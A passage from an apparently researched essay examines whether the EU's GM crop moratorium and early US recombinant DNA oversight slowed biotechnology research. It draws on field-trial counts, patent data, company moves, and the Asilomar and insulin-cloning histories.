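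Press reports gave other figures for the decline in field trials. "About 80 per cent" comes from a Fraunhofer Institute announcement, which CORDIS reproduced as *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, and seems to be a loose rounding. The 87% figure comes from a Nature Biotechnology news story, which GMWatch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003). The story compared the 254 notifications of 1998 with an estimate of 33 for 2002. That estimate was too low, since a later count in the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008) was 56.

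The United States had no such collapse. Its annual number of trials peaked at 1,141 in 2002. American and European totals are not directly comparable, because the American system requires a new notification every year while a European one can cover several years. But that difference cannot explain why the European total fell by three quarters while the American total held up.

The 2003 study also included a survey, carried out by questionnaire and interview between February and April 2002. Of 165 respondents, 39% had cancelled at least one GM research project in the previous four years. Menrad breaks the answers down:

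| Respondents | Number | Had cancelled a project |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 28 | 67.5% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 33 | 54.5% |
| University institutes | 44 | 25.0% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 21.6% |

The share among all the private companies was 61%, according to a Commission press release that Times Higher Education reprinted as *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003).

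Companies routinely drop research projects, and one with fifty projects is more likely to have cancelled at least one than a university institute with two. The survey had no American comparison group, so we can't tell how many cancellations were normal. The percentages also don't measure how much research was lost, since a company that ended one project out of fifty counts the same as one that closed its laboratory.

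The most common reasons respondents gave for cancellations were legal and commercial. The legal reasons included the unclear situation in the EU and unclear or demanding requirements for safety tests. The main commercial reason was that consumers and users did not want GM products. Menrad reports that between 16% and 21% of all respondents marked these reasons, but most respondents had cancelled nothing and so had no reason to give. Universities and public institutes more often mentioned a lack of money or doubts about whether the science would work.

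The companies blamed the law and the market about equally. Lheureux and Menrad still attribute the fall in trials "mainly" to the moratorium. They have a good argument, since a company that sees no route to approval has little reason to pay for a trial. But there is evidence of other causes. Trials recovered only partly after the moratorium ended, reaching 111 in 2007, when the EU had twelve more members. The fifteen older members had about 80 of those trials, a third of the 1998 level. By then something other than the moratorium was holding trials down, whether the stricter new laws, national politics or the lack of buyers.

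### Shoppers, supermarkets and vandals

European opinion had turned against GM food before ministers met in Luxembourg. Support for GM crops fell in nearly every EU country between 1996 and 1999, according to the Commission's regular opinion surveys. The BSE (mad cow disease) crisis of the same period had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it damaged trust in food safety authorities. In the 2002 survey, which covered about 16,500 people, GM food had overall support in only four countries: Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Finland. Europeans did strongly support biotechnology in medicine.

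Public opinion is therefore a confounder, because it made GM crops hard to sell and gave governments a reason to block them. Even without a moratorium, companies would have faced customers who did not want the product.

Retailers dropped some GM products voluntarily. In 1996, British supermarkets began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes and labelled as such. It sold well at first, but they withdrew it in 1999, while it was still legal. EU law did not require supermarkets to avoid GM feed either, but Corporate Watch, a campaign group opposed to GM crops, reported a few years later that most large British supermarkets had stopped using it for most of their meat and dairy products.

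Buyers can keep a genetically modified crop off the market even where there is no moratorium. The United States had none in 2004, when Monsanto stopped trying to bring a herbicide-tolerant wheat to market because importing countries objected and American growers feared losing their exports.

Vandals also stopped some trials. In France they destroyed 19 of the 56 planted in 2003. Regulators seldom turned trials down. In the first years of the new directive, authorities across the EU received 245 applications and refused 27, more than half of them in Hungary. A refusal rate of 11% can't explain a fall of three quarters, though companies that expected trouble may never have applied.

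The burden may have been heavier for small organisations. Research institutes submitted about half of all trial notifications in 2002 but only 15% in 2007, while the share of large companies rose to almost 80%. The European Commission's 2008 report lists possible explanations, including the costs of paperwork, monitoring and vandalism, and scientists moving on to other work.

All member states were under the same directive, so comparing them helps a little to separate these causes. Italy had 272 trial notifications from 1991 to 2001, Britain 209 and Spain 180. Under the new directive, up to the end of 2007, Italy and Britain had six each and Spain had 162. Spain requires a fresh notification every year, which inflates its total, but far too little to explain the difference. Spanish farmers were already growing GM maize, and the Spanish public was among the least hostile in Europe. EU law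 alone did not prevent trials. The comparison cannot show whether customers, protesters or national officials caused the decline in Italy and Britain, since each country's authority decided on its own trials.

In Spain, the politics of the moratorium also led a company to hold back a crop, though the law did not require it to. The area of GM maize stayed at 20,000 to 25,000 hectares from 1998 to 2002, about 4% to 5% of the country's maize. Menrad explains that Syngenta, which sold the seed, had agreed to limit supply until the moratorium ended.

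Imports of animal feed continued throughout. The 1996 soybean approval stayed valid, and European livestock farmers depended on imported soya. Joanna Dupont-Inglis, secretary general of the industry association EuropaBio, later described the EU as the world's second-largest importer of GM farm commodities. By January 2004, half of the 22 applications pending under the new directive were only for importing and processing a crop, not growing it.

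Labelling rules probably helped to keep this trade going. Shoppers could refuse GM tomato purée because the tins were labelled, but meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed needed no label, before or after the 2003 law, and most shoppers could not identify them. The effects of the law and the market are hard to separate because the labelling rules determined which products consumers could reject. However, labels did not make people dislike GM food, and 95% of Europeans in the 2002 survey wanted to be able to choose.

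### From national bans to gene editing

Europe still grew few GM crops after the moratorium ended. In June 2005 the Commission asked ministers to lift eight national bans or restrictions on approved products. The ministers voted against all eight proposals, as Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005) reports, even though the EU's scientific committees had found no new evidence to justify the bans. The EU's total area of GM crops later passed 100,000 hectares but had never reached 150,000 by 2018.

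In 2015 the EU ended this dispute with its members by letting them ban the growing of GM crops for reasons unrelated to safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries opted out for their whole territory. MON 810 was then the only GM crop that European farmers grew, and none of the five countries where they grew it had opted out. The opt-outs therefore stopped no cultivation when they took effect. They could still matter later, because seed companies could infer from them that most of Europe would stay closed to any new crop.

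A court decision in July 2018 mattered more for research. By then plant scientists were using gene editing, which can make a small change at a chosen place in a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. The European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the 2001 directive. Older methods of creating mutations, such as exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, remained exempt because of their long safety record. A gene-edited plant could therefore face years of assessment that would not be required if the same change had been made by an older method.

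The EU has since changed this with Regulation 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, which divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two categories (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). Plants that meet criteria for equivalence to conventional plants will go through a simplified procedure. The rest stay under an adapted version of the GM rules, and member states may still ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

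The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), but breeders cannot use most of it yet. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* gives a delay of two years, which ends in July 2028. The regulation also faces two court challenges, one from Slovakia and one from a group that includes German organic plant breeders. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September 2026 that the EU courts had registered both.

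According to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, the coalition of breeders, farmers and food businesses challenging the new regulation says that Europe has grown almost no GM crops "due to opposition from consumers and the market". The coalition has a reason to stress public opposition, just as seed companies have a reason to stress the law.

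### Were these early safety rules?

The 1990 directive took effect in October 1991, before anyone in Europe or America was selling a GM food crop. Trials grew quickly under it, from a handful in 1991 to more than 250 a year by 1997 or 1998. The EU approved its first GM crop, a herbicide-tolerant tobacco, in June 1994, weeks after the first GM tomato went on sale in the United States. This record suggests that early rules alone were not enough to drive the technology away.

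The collapse came later, when governments stopped applying the approval procedure they had agreed on. By June 1999 American farmers had been growing GM soybeans and cotton commercially for three years. Europe's experience is therefore better evidence of what happens when governments stop making decisions about a technology already on the market and do not say when they will resume. It is a poor test of regulating a new technology at the outset. Companies complained about the "constantly changing regulatory environment" as well as about the strictness of the rules.

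The directive helped make the later blockage possible. It required special approval for every GM crop and let each government object, while American regulators mostly treated GM crops like conventional ones. But the directive had been in force for seven years before European politicians used it to stall approvals, and they did so after a food scare and a fall in public support that the directive had not caused. A different law might have made the stoppage harder, but it would not have made Europeans willing to buy the food.

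## Did the crop rules cost Europe its lead in plant biotechnology?

European scientists helped invent genetically modified crops, which European shoppers later refused. In the 1970s Marc Van Montagu, Jeff Schell and their colleagues at Ghent University in Belgium studied *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants. They found that it carries a large extra piece of DNA, the Ti plasmid, and transfers part of it into the plant's cells. Researchers could therefore remove the harmful genes, put in a useful one and let the bacterium deliver it. This became the usual way to modify broad-leaved crops such as soybeans, cotton and tomatoes.

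In the early 1980s Van Montagu founded the company Plant Genetic Systems, which developed insect-resistant plants, herbicide-tolerant plants and a way of producing hybrid seed. Menrad reports that by 2003 almost all of the world's GM cropland was planted with crops that were insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant or both.

Europe's strength went beyond Ghent. In a 2019 history of the field, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, credits researchers at Leiden in the Netherlands with the first genetically engineered plant, a tobacco, in 1981. Belgium, France and Britain, together with the United States and Canada, accounted for nearly 95% of the GM crops released by the early 1990s, mostly in field trials.

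None of this put Europe clearly ahead. Californian scientists had invented recombinant DNA, and American groups worked on *Agrobacterium* at the same time as the Ghent group. In 2013 Van Montagu shared the World Food Prize with two Americans, one of them from Monsanto. The United States was stronger in biotechnology as a whole. Eleven of the twenty institutions with the most-cited biotechnology patents between 1978 and 1995 were American, according to *Is Intellectual Property Right Legislation Constraining the Agri-Food Biotechnology Sector* (Fernández Díez and Corripio Gil-Delgado, 2003).

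American firms were also quicker to prepare for the market. Between 1995 and 1997 Monsanto bought the biotechnology firms Agracetus and Calgene and several seed companies, including DeKalb and Asgrow, so it had seed to put its genes into. Plant Genetic Systems was much smaller, and the German company AgrEvo bought it in 1996. American firms were therefore ahead in selling GM crops before the moratorium, although Europe shared the lead in inventing them.

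### The patent gap

WIPO calculated the share of all patenting that concerned plant biotechnology, separately for American and EU applicants. The two shares rose roughly in parallel from the 1980s, until the American share pulled away.

WIPO's publications give different dates for the gap and the moratorium. The 2019 report starts the gap in 1997 and dates the moratorium from 1998 to 2004. *The Global Roots of Innovation in Plant Biotechnology* (Graff and Hamdan-Livramento, 2019), the working paper behind the report, starts the gap in 1995 and dates the moratorium from 1993 to 2003. A WIPO web page on innovation policy also starts the gap in 1995 but places the moratorium in the "mid-1990s".

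The earlier dates for the moratorium are wrong. The EU was still approving GM crops in 1998, and Johnson and Hanrahan (2005), in *Agricultural Biotechnology*, a briefing for the US Congress, date the moratorium from 1998 to May 2004. The gap therefore opened between one and three years before approvals stopped, not at the same time, as the earlier dates suggest. The research behind a patent usually starts earlier still, so the moratorium cannot have caused the gap to open.

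Field trials kept increasing until 1997 or 1998, which suggests that companies did not expect the European market to close. But they may have expected it, since any government could object to a crop under the 1990 directive, and a company might have kept testing plants it had already developed while starting work on fewer new ones.

The gap may also have opened because Americans sped up. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically modified organisms, and Congress made it easier for universities to patent publicly funded research. By 1985 the patent office was accepting applications for engineered plants. Start-ups multiplied, and their crops reached farmers in the mid-1990s. These changes could have raised American patenting regardless of what Europe did.

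The moratorium could still have widened the gap. WIPO found that from 1998, EU applicants filed plant biotechnology patents no faster than they filed patents in general, and perhaps more slowly. On its web page, WIPO goes further and says the moratorium "appears to have slowed down patent filings in the region ever since". But it accepts on the same page that nobody can say conclusively whether the moratorium was the cause "without further research".

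Another limit is that the figures measure plant patents as a share of each region's own patents, so they do not show that Europeans made fewer plant inventions than before. If Europeans filed 100 plant patents out of 10,000 in one year and 150 out of 15,000 some years later, the share would stay at 1% although the number had risen by half. The EU figures also leave out Switzerland, a leading country for plant patents and the home of Syngenta. When the British firm AstraZeneca and the Swiss firm Novartis combined their farm businesses to form Syngenta, some patents that would have counted as British may have become Swiss. The EU figures could also be too high, because multinationals usually file under the name of their headquarters. An invention from a German company's American laboratory may therefore count as German.

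Scientific papers and new firms show a similar decline. Menrad reports that plant research was the only branch of biotechnology in which the EU's relative output of publications shrank between 1995–96 and 1999–2000. He attributes this to legal uncertainty about crops, which he thinks discouraged even basic research. Fernández Díez and Corripio Gil-Delgado report that food and farming companies fell from about 15% of new EU biotechnology firms in 1995 to under 5% in 2000, while the share making medicines rose from 35% to more than half. Both declines are relative, so a boom in medical biotechnology would produce them even if plant biotechnology had not shrunk. Both periods also include several years before the moratorium, so the timing of the declines is again uncertain.

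### Where the companies went

Some of the best-known departures came after the moratorium ended. In November 2004 Bayer withdrew its last GM seeds from the British approval process, according to *Weekly Watch number 100* (Robinson, 2004), a newsletter from the campaign group GMWatch. The following week, *Weekly Watch number 101* (GMWatch, 2004) reported that Syngenta had stopped all its European field trials and was moving its biotechnology research to the United States. It gave public resistance, the difficulty of getting approval and the lack of a market as the reasons. The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to the United States in 2012 and stopped developing GM crops for the EU.

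WIPO also cites a US Department of Agriculture study that found that many European companies had moved their research abroad and that others had switched from crops to medicines and biofuels. European universities still do basic research in plant genetics, but their results have little chance of being used on European farms.

These moves are better evidence of harm than the patents, because companies named the rules as one of their reasons. A companion paper, *Regulatory Factors Affecting the Agri-Food Biotechnology Sector in the European Union* (Fernández Díez and Corripio Gil-Delgado, 2003), reports that the industry also gave uncertain regulation as a main reason for investing in something other than plants.

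The moratorium applied to European and American sellers alike. Monsanto could not get new crops approved in Europe, while Bayer was free to sell seed in Iowa. Johnson and Hanrahan mention an estimate that American maize growers lost about $300 million a year in exports. The rules may still have hurt European companies more, most likely because some research has to be done where the crop is grown. Breeders need to cross a GM plant with local varieties and test it in local fields, so a country that grows no GM crops is a poor place to develop them. A multinational can move that work abroad, but a small Belgian or Dutch firm may not be able to.

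Graff and Hamdan-Livramento cite research showing that the best predictor of a region's future output of plant inventions is its past output. A few bad years could therefore weaken a region long after the rule that caused them has ended, but the same finding would also help explain why an American lead that began before the moratorium kept growing.

Europe's position looks very different when measured by company ownership. By 2001, mergers had reduced about thirty seed and pesticide companies to six, three of them European.

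| Company in 2001 | Home | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Monsanto | United States | Bayer agreed to buy it in 2016 |
| DuPont and Dow | United States | They merged, and their farm business became Corteva |
| Bayer | Germany | Became the owner of Monsanto |
| BASF | Germany | Stopped developing GM crops for the EU in 2012 |
| Syngenta | Switzerland | ChemChina, a Chinese company, bought it in 2017 |

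Bayer, a German company, now owns Monsanto, the American firm that did most to bring GM crops to market. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulation destroyed the European industry, but ownership mainly determines who makes the decisions and receives the profits. Bayer bought skills, seeds and patents that Monsanto had built up in America, and the purchase did not bring GM crops to German fields. Ownership, headquarters and research can even be in three different countries, as at Syngenta, which has a Chinese owner, a Swiss head office and, since the mid-2000s, biotechnology research in the United States.

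Research did not leave Europe altogether, and Europe fell much further behind in growing GM crops than in inventing them. In *How GMOs can eliminate world hunger*, an interview with Van Montagu, Boudry (2023) describes Ghent as still a major centre of biotechnology. Boudry lives there and admires Van Montagu, which may bias the description, but WIPO's maps of inventors and authors also show that Europe kept a strong position. In the two decades to 2017, Germany was among the top four countries for plant biotechnology, with the United States, China and Japan. Switzerland was also in the top five for patents, and France was in the top five for scientific papers.

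### Did a weak industry come first?

Gregory Graff, who co-wrote the WIPO working paper, and the economist David Zilberman have argued since 2004 that Europe's weak position may have helped cause its strict rules, which would be reverse causation.

Their argument starts from the fact that GM seeds compete with pesticides. Farmers whose maize makes its own insecticide need to buy less of it, and those whose soybeans tolerate one herbicide can use that one and stop buying others. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015), in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, report that sales of farm chemicals fell by 10% around 2000 as farmers spent the money on GM seeds instead. Many of the companies that lost sales were European, while most GM seed companies were American. European chemical firms therefore had a reason to welcome strict rules, at least until they could catch up, and European governments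 had a smaller domestic GM seed industry to defend.

Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) add that costly approval can suit even the companies that sell GM seeds, because it keeps out smaller rivals. In India, for example, Monsanto and its partner Mahyco had no patent on the gene in their insect-resistant cotton. Other seed companies could legally have used the gene, but they would have had to repeat expensive safety tests or pay for access to the existing data. Nearly all paid, and for about four years no competing gene had approval. Graff and colleagues also doubt that public opinion explains the difference between Europe and America, since surveys found similar attitudes at first. They suggest that the interests that shaped the law may also have partly shaped public opinion.

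One weakness of the argument is that Zilberman and colleagues describe genetic engineering as "an American technology" that Europe imported. That description fits the first products better than the science, and it overlooks the research in Ghent and Leiden and the European field trials.

European chemical companies were also investing in the technology at the time. The pesticide company AgrEvo bought Plant Genetic Systems, the British firm Zeneca bought a Dutch biotechnology company in 1997, and BASF set up joint ventures with German research institutes in 1997 and 1998. It would have been odd to spend this money while hoping that Europe would keep the technology out for good. A company could have wanted both a stake in GM crops and a delay, but it would not then have been simply opposed to them.

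Above all, the evidence concerns what the companies stood to gain, which doesn't prove that they acted on it. Zilberman and colleagues say only that the fear of losses "may have motivated them" to support regulation. Lobbying records or letters to ministers from the 1990s would be much stronger evidence than sales figures from around 2000, when the moratorium had already begun.

Lynch and Vogel (2001), in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, instead explain the crop rules as part of a new European approach to risk in general. The United States had the stricter environmental policies until the 1980s, and Europe became more cautious afterwards. If Europe was tightening its rules on many products, pesticide makers' interests are not needed to explain its rules on seeds. However, a summary of their paper by Just Food also lists the greater political strength and economic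 importance of biotechnology firms in America as a factor. This partly agrees with Graff and Zilberman's explanation, because it means a strong industry helped keep American rules light.

Causation could have run both ways, with a weak industry making strict rules more likely and the rules then weakening it further. In that case the rules did harm, but a simple comparison with America exaggerates how much. Zilberman and colleagues also give weight to the food scares of the 1990s, and think that shoppers and companies adapted to the strict rules once they were in place and then resisted change. Graff and Hamdan-Livramento believe that, whatever the motives behind them, the rules "arguably had a chilling effect" on European research.

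### Patents, shoppers, mergers and soya

European patent law was less favourable to plant inventors than American law. It did not allow patents on plant varieties, and it let officials refuse a patent on moral grounds. In a case decided in 1995, opponents of a patent held by Plant Genetic Systems argued that inventions likely to damage the environment should not qualify. An EU directive confirmed in July 1998 that inventors could patent biological material they had isolated from nature. Patents were therefore in doubt during the years when the gap opened.

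Even so, Fernández Díez and Corripio Gil-Delgado found no clear evidence that patent law was the main legal obstacle. The moral exception also applied to medical biotechnology, which was growing. A Belgian company could also apply for patents in the United States, so poor protection at home did not stop it from patenting. In the 2002 survey of European laboratories, few respondents gave patent problems as a reason for cancelling a project.

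Demand is a more serious alternative explanation. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* also describes a split in European opinion between medicine and food, which matches the movement of new firms out of food and into medicine. This match doesn't show whether demand or regulation moved the firms, because the moratorium also affected crops and not medicines. But American buyers had stopped Monsanto's GM potatoes before its wheat. McDonald's decided not to buy the potatoes, partly because activists threatened to picket its restaurants, and Monsanto dropped the crop.

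Mergers closed or absorbed small European firms, but they explain less of Europe's lost lead because the American industry became concentrated too. Regulation may also have caused some of the mergers. Fernández Díez and Corripio Gil-Delgado cite economists who attribute deals such as Bayer's purchase of Aventis CropScience partly to the cost of meeting new environmental standards and partly to consumers' reluctance to buy GM products.

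Differences in farming explain part of the gap in GM cultivation. Soybeans covered 61% of the world's GM cropland in 2003, and Europe imported its soya mainly from the Americas, so it could never have matched the American area under GM crops, whatever its laws. Maize is a fairer comparison, because Europe grew nearly all the maize it consumed. NCFAP's *Plant Biotechnology potential impact for improving pest management in European agriculture* (2015), a study paid for by Monsanto, Syngenta and two industry associations, points out that many of the same pests attack crops on both continents and that European researchers were already testing GM crops against them. European farmers had some use for the technology, though less than American farmers did.

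### Gene editing as a second test

Gene editing could provide a clearer test, because we know exactly when a court ruling put gene-edited plants under the GM rules: July 2018. European laboratories again helped with the invention. WIPO credits the universities of Vienna and Vilnius, along with American institutions, with developing the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 in 2012.

Patents could provide a test. One would count gene-editing patents on plants by country before and after the ruling, and compare them with medical gene-editing patents from the same countries. If Europe fell behind other countries in plant patents after 2018 but not in medical ones, the ruling would be the obvious explanation. It would be a less obvious one if Europe was already behind by 2016, although companies might have been worrying for years about how the court would decide.

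A country's share of world patents would be misleading on its own. China's public spending on agricultural research grew from about $1 billion in 1990 to more than $9 billion in 2013, so Europe's share might have fallen under any law. WIPO suggests on its web page that the ruling "may have had a further chilling effect", but its patent figures stop in 2016, two years before the ruling, so they can't show one. For now, the evidence from gene editing does little to support either side.

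### How much of the loss was due to the rules?

The political scientist Robert Paarlberg is certain that the rules did great damage. In *Europe Is Sinking Biotech—Again* (2021), he argues that European caution has held back crop science since the 1990s, first by rejecting GM crops and then by treating gene-edited ones the same way. He thinks the rules have no scientific basis. In earlier work he also criticised poor countries for copying them, which he said harmed their own farmers.

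Even if he is right about all of this, Europe may not have lost a lead. His main charge is that Europe slowed the technology for everybody. Zilberman and colleagues link Europe's restrictions, together with the failure of Monsanto's potatoes, to a general contraction in research on new GM crops around that time. European policy also harmed a company in Missouri that dropped a crop because Europeans would not import it. Such losses make the world poorer, but they do not move the technology from Europe to America.

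On the four-part test, Europe shared the lead in research, and the moratorium was binding because it kept new crops off the market. Europe's failure to grow GM crops has lasted more than two decades, and some of the research that left has not returned. The third part, whether the rules caused the loss, is harder to establish. The patent gap opened too early for the moratorium to have caused it, and no study has separated the effect of the rules from the effect of the public hostility that kept them in place.

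This is still the strongest of the three cases. Britain had no petrol car industry to lose when the Locomotive Acts began to matter, and the United States regulated recombinant DNA early and stayed ahead. Europe had leading scientists, a promising company and hundreds of field trials, and much of this activity shrank or moved away while the companies involved complained about the rules. Regulation very likely caused Europe to lose some research and some of its smaller firms.

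Without the moratorium, Europe would probably have had more trials, more companies like Plant Genetic Systems and more GM maize. It would still have had supermarkets that refused to stock GM food, and Monsanto would still have been ahead in selling seed.

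## Did recombinant DNA oversight slow research in the United States?

Europe stopped approving GM crops after American farmers had begun to grow them. American oversight of recombinant DNA, the technique behind those crops, began much earlier in the technology's development. Leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments in 1974, a year after Californian scientists had found an easy way to do them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines in 1976, before any company had a product to sell. Most of the world's molecular biologists worked in the United States, so it had the most to lose if early rules drove research away.

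### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course, her instructor called Berg to object that the altered bacteria might infect people and carry cancer genes. Berg could not rule this out and put off that part of the work.

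Some evidence about the virus itself was reassuring. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and that by 1973 researchers had seen no change in their cancer rates. But nobody knew what the virus's genes would do inside gut bacteria.

The question became urgent in 1973, when Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed how simple the technique could be. They used an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, inserted a foreign gene into the gap and put the ring into *E. coli*. As the bacteria multiplied, they copied the foreign gene. Biologists call this cloning a gene, and the plasmid that carries the gene is called a vector.

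In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists throughout the world to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. The committee advised caution, but not a halt, for work with other animal genes. Cook-Deegan reports no known violation of this pause in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US bioethics commission. But the pause did not stop preparations to profit from the technique. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Cohen and Boyer both signed the call, and that Stanford applied for a patent on their method in November 1974.

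About 150 molecular biologists, 60 of them from abroad, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. James Watson, who had helped to start it, now wanted to resume work without the detailed restrictions being proposed. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, promoted using vectors and bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last morning, a large majority voted to resume work under safeguards. Four or five people voted against, including Watson and Cohen. An NIH committee adopted the agreement as interim rules within a day of the meeting's end.

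### Containment and committees

The full guidelines, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976, set a level of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating fine sprays |
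| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory than outside, so that air flows in |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the deadliest germs |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut |
| EK2 | K-12 so weakened that about one bacterium in 100 million survives outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers have also tested by feeding it to animals |

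Scientists suspected that animal and human DNA might contain hidden cancer viruses, so they placed many experiments with it in the stricter categories. This burdened medical research heavily, because experiments with the genes for useful human proteins were among those that required the scarcest laboratories.

Each institution had a biosafety committee. At the national level, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met about every three months to assess new vectors. A vector needed both the national committee's approval and certification by the director of NIH before anyone could use it.

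Donald Fredrickson, who was that director, thought the scientists had brought some of the bureaucracy on themselves. He writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they did not want local colleagues second-guessing their experiments and preferred that NIH headquarters make the decisions. As a result, they needed NIH's advance permission for every change to a project, and the office handling their requests admitted to being "desperately understaffed".

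The guidelines were conditions of public funding and did not have the force of law. They applied to research funded by NIH, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own. They did not bind private companies, although some later submitted their plans voluntarily. Because the federal government paid for most of the research, few university scientists could ignore the rules without risking their funding. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants after he broke both the guidelines and the rules that protect human subjects by putting recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy in 1980.

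### Two and a half years without a revision

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed changing within six months. But NIH had not included a procedure for revising them, and they remained "practically frozen" until January 1979.

During that time the evidence of danger grew weaker. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, scientists reviewed what they knew about *E. coli* K-12 and dismissed the idea that it might become an epidemic germ. Two British bacteriologists had already presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 seldom passed its plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more experts on infection before they wrote the rules.

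Researchers also showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature. Others discovered introns, stretches inside animal genes that a cell has to remove before it can use the instructions. Bacteria can't remove them, so a stray animal gene was less likely to do anything harmful in a bacterium.

The restrictions made the risk harder to measure because they limited the experiments that could have tested it. One group of opponents sued to stop an NIH study of the hazards, but a federal court refused to block it in March 1978.

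The national committee began revising the guidelines in January 1977 and delivered a draft that September. NIH held a hearing in December and published a new version in July 1978. After another hearing and 170 letters, the revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, two years after the work began. They exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and gave institutions more responsibility. They also set out a process for further changes, which NIH made quickly in the early 1980s. By about 1982, local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

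### Cambridge and Congress

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), imposed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in the summer of 1976, after NIH had issued its guidelines. The moratorium was to last until the city's citizens and council were satisfied that the research was safe. The city appointed a citizens' committee to investigate and lifted the ban after about seven months, in early 1977. Cook-Deegan reports that several other local governments passed similar ordinances, so the National Library of Medicine is wrong to say that no local controls became law. Fredrickson feared a "Balkanization" of research, with different rules in every town.

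Congress considered national controls at the same time. In February 1977 Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the first of that Congress's twelve bills to regulate the research. Some included heavy penalties, but none passed. A statute would probably have been harder to loosen than the guidelines, because Congress would have had to amend it each time the evidence changed.

The guidelines helped prevent a law by showing that some oversight already existed. Cook-Deegan also mentions growing agreement that the dangers were small, the first successes in cloning useful genes, and energetic lobbying by scientists. Luck may also have helped. In March 1977, while Congress was considering the bills, scientists at UCSF knew their laboratory had broken the rules, but the press did not report it until September. Cook-Deegan thinks earlier publicity might have led to a stricter law.

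### The race to clone insulin

The laboratory that broke the rules was trying to clone the gene for insulin. Diabetics then relied on insulin from cattle and pigs, which caused allergic reactions in about 5% of patients, according to Time's *With a little help from E. coli*. Bacteria carrying the human gene might supply better insulin in any quantity. The main competitors were William Rutter and Howard Goodman's group at UCSF, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, and Genentech, a company that Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded in April 1976.

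The UCSF group started with the rat gene. By January 1977, NIH had certified only two vectors for use with mammalian DNA. Rutter later testified that his scientists delayed their experiments to wait for a better one. They preferred pBR322, a plasmid that Boyer's laboratory at the same university had designed to make cloning easier and less likely to spread genes between bacteria. The national committee provisionally approved it in mid-January. Axel Ullrich, a researcher newly arrived from Germany, heard the news by telephone and began work, apparently unaware that approval and certification were different.

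Ullrich had already cloned DNA in pBR322 by 4 February, when the laboratory learned that nobody was yet allowed to use that vector. The group kept analysing the clones until early March, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. NIH certified another vector, pMB9, on 18 April. On 23 May, the group announced that it had used pMB9 to clone the rat gene. NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July, after safety tests. Cook-Deegan concludes that the forbidden experiments had been safer than the permitted ones.

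The permitted experiments probably did not produce the published results. In a 1995 patent case, a federal judge found that the DNA sequences in the group's paper came from the forbidden clones. Gilbert, an expert witness, had compared the two sets of fragments and found that they started and stopped at the same places, which would be very unlikely if the group had repeated the work. The judge refused to enforce the university's patent because the university had concealed the source of the sequences. An appeals court reversed that part of the decision in 1997 but held the patent's claims invalid on other grounds.

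The case gives an unusually precise measure of delay. A laboratory that was ready in mid-January and obeyed the rules would have waited three months for pMB9 or almost six for pBR322. It could have used an older vector in the meantime, but these were less effective. The UCSF group may have avoided most of the delay by breaking the rules. The judge thought it impossible to say whether the university would have applied for its patent first if it had followed the same rules as its competitors.

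Gilbert's group at Harvard struggled to find a suitable laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reports that Gilbert spent a year using a P3 laboratory at MIT because Harvard had not finished building its own. In July 1978 his group had bacteria making rat proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. The team needed a P4 laboratory to work with the human gene, and very few existed. Late that summer it went to Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare research centre.

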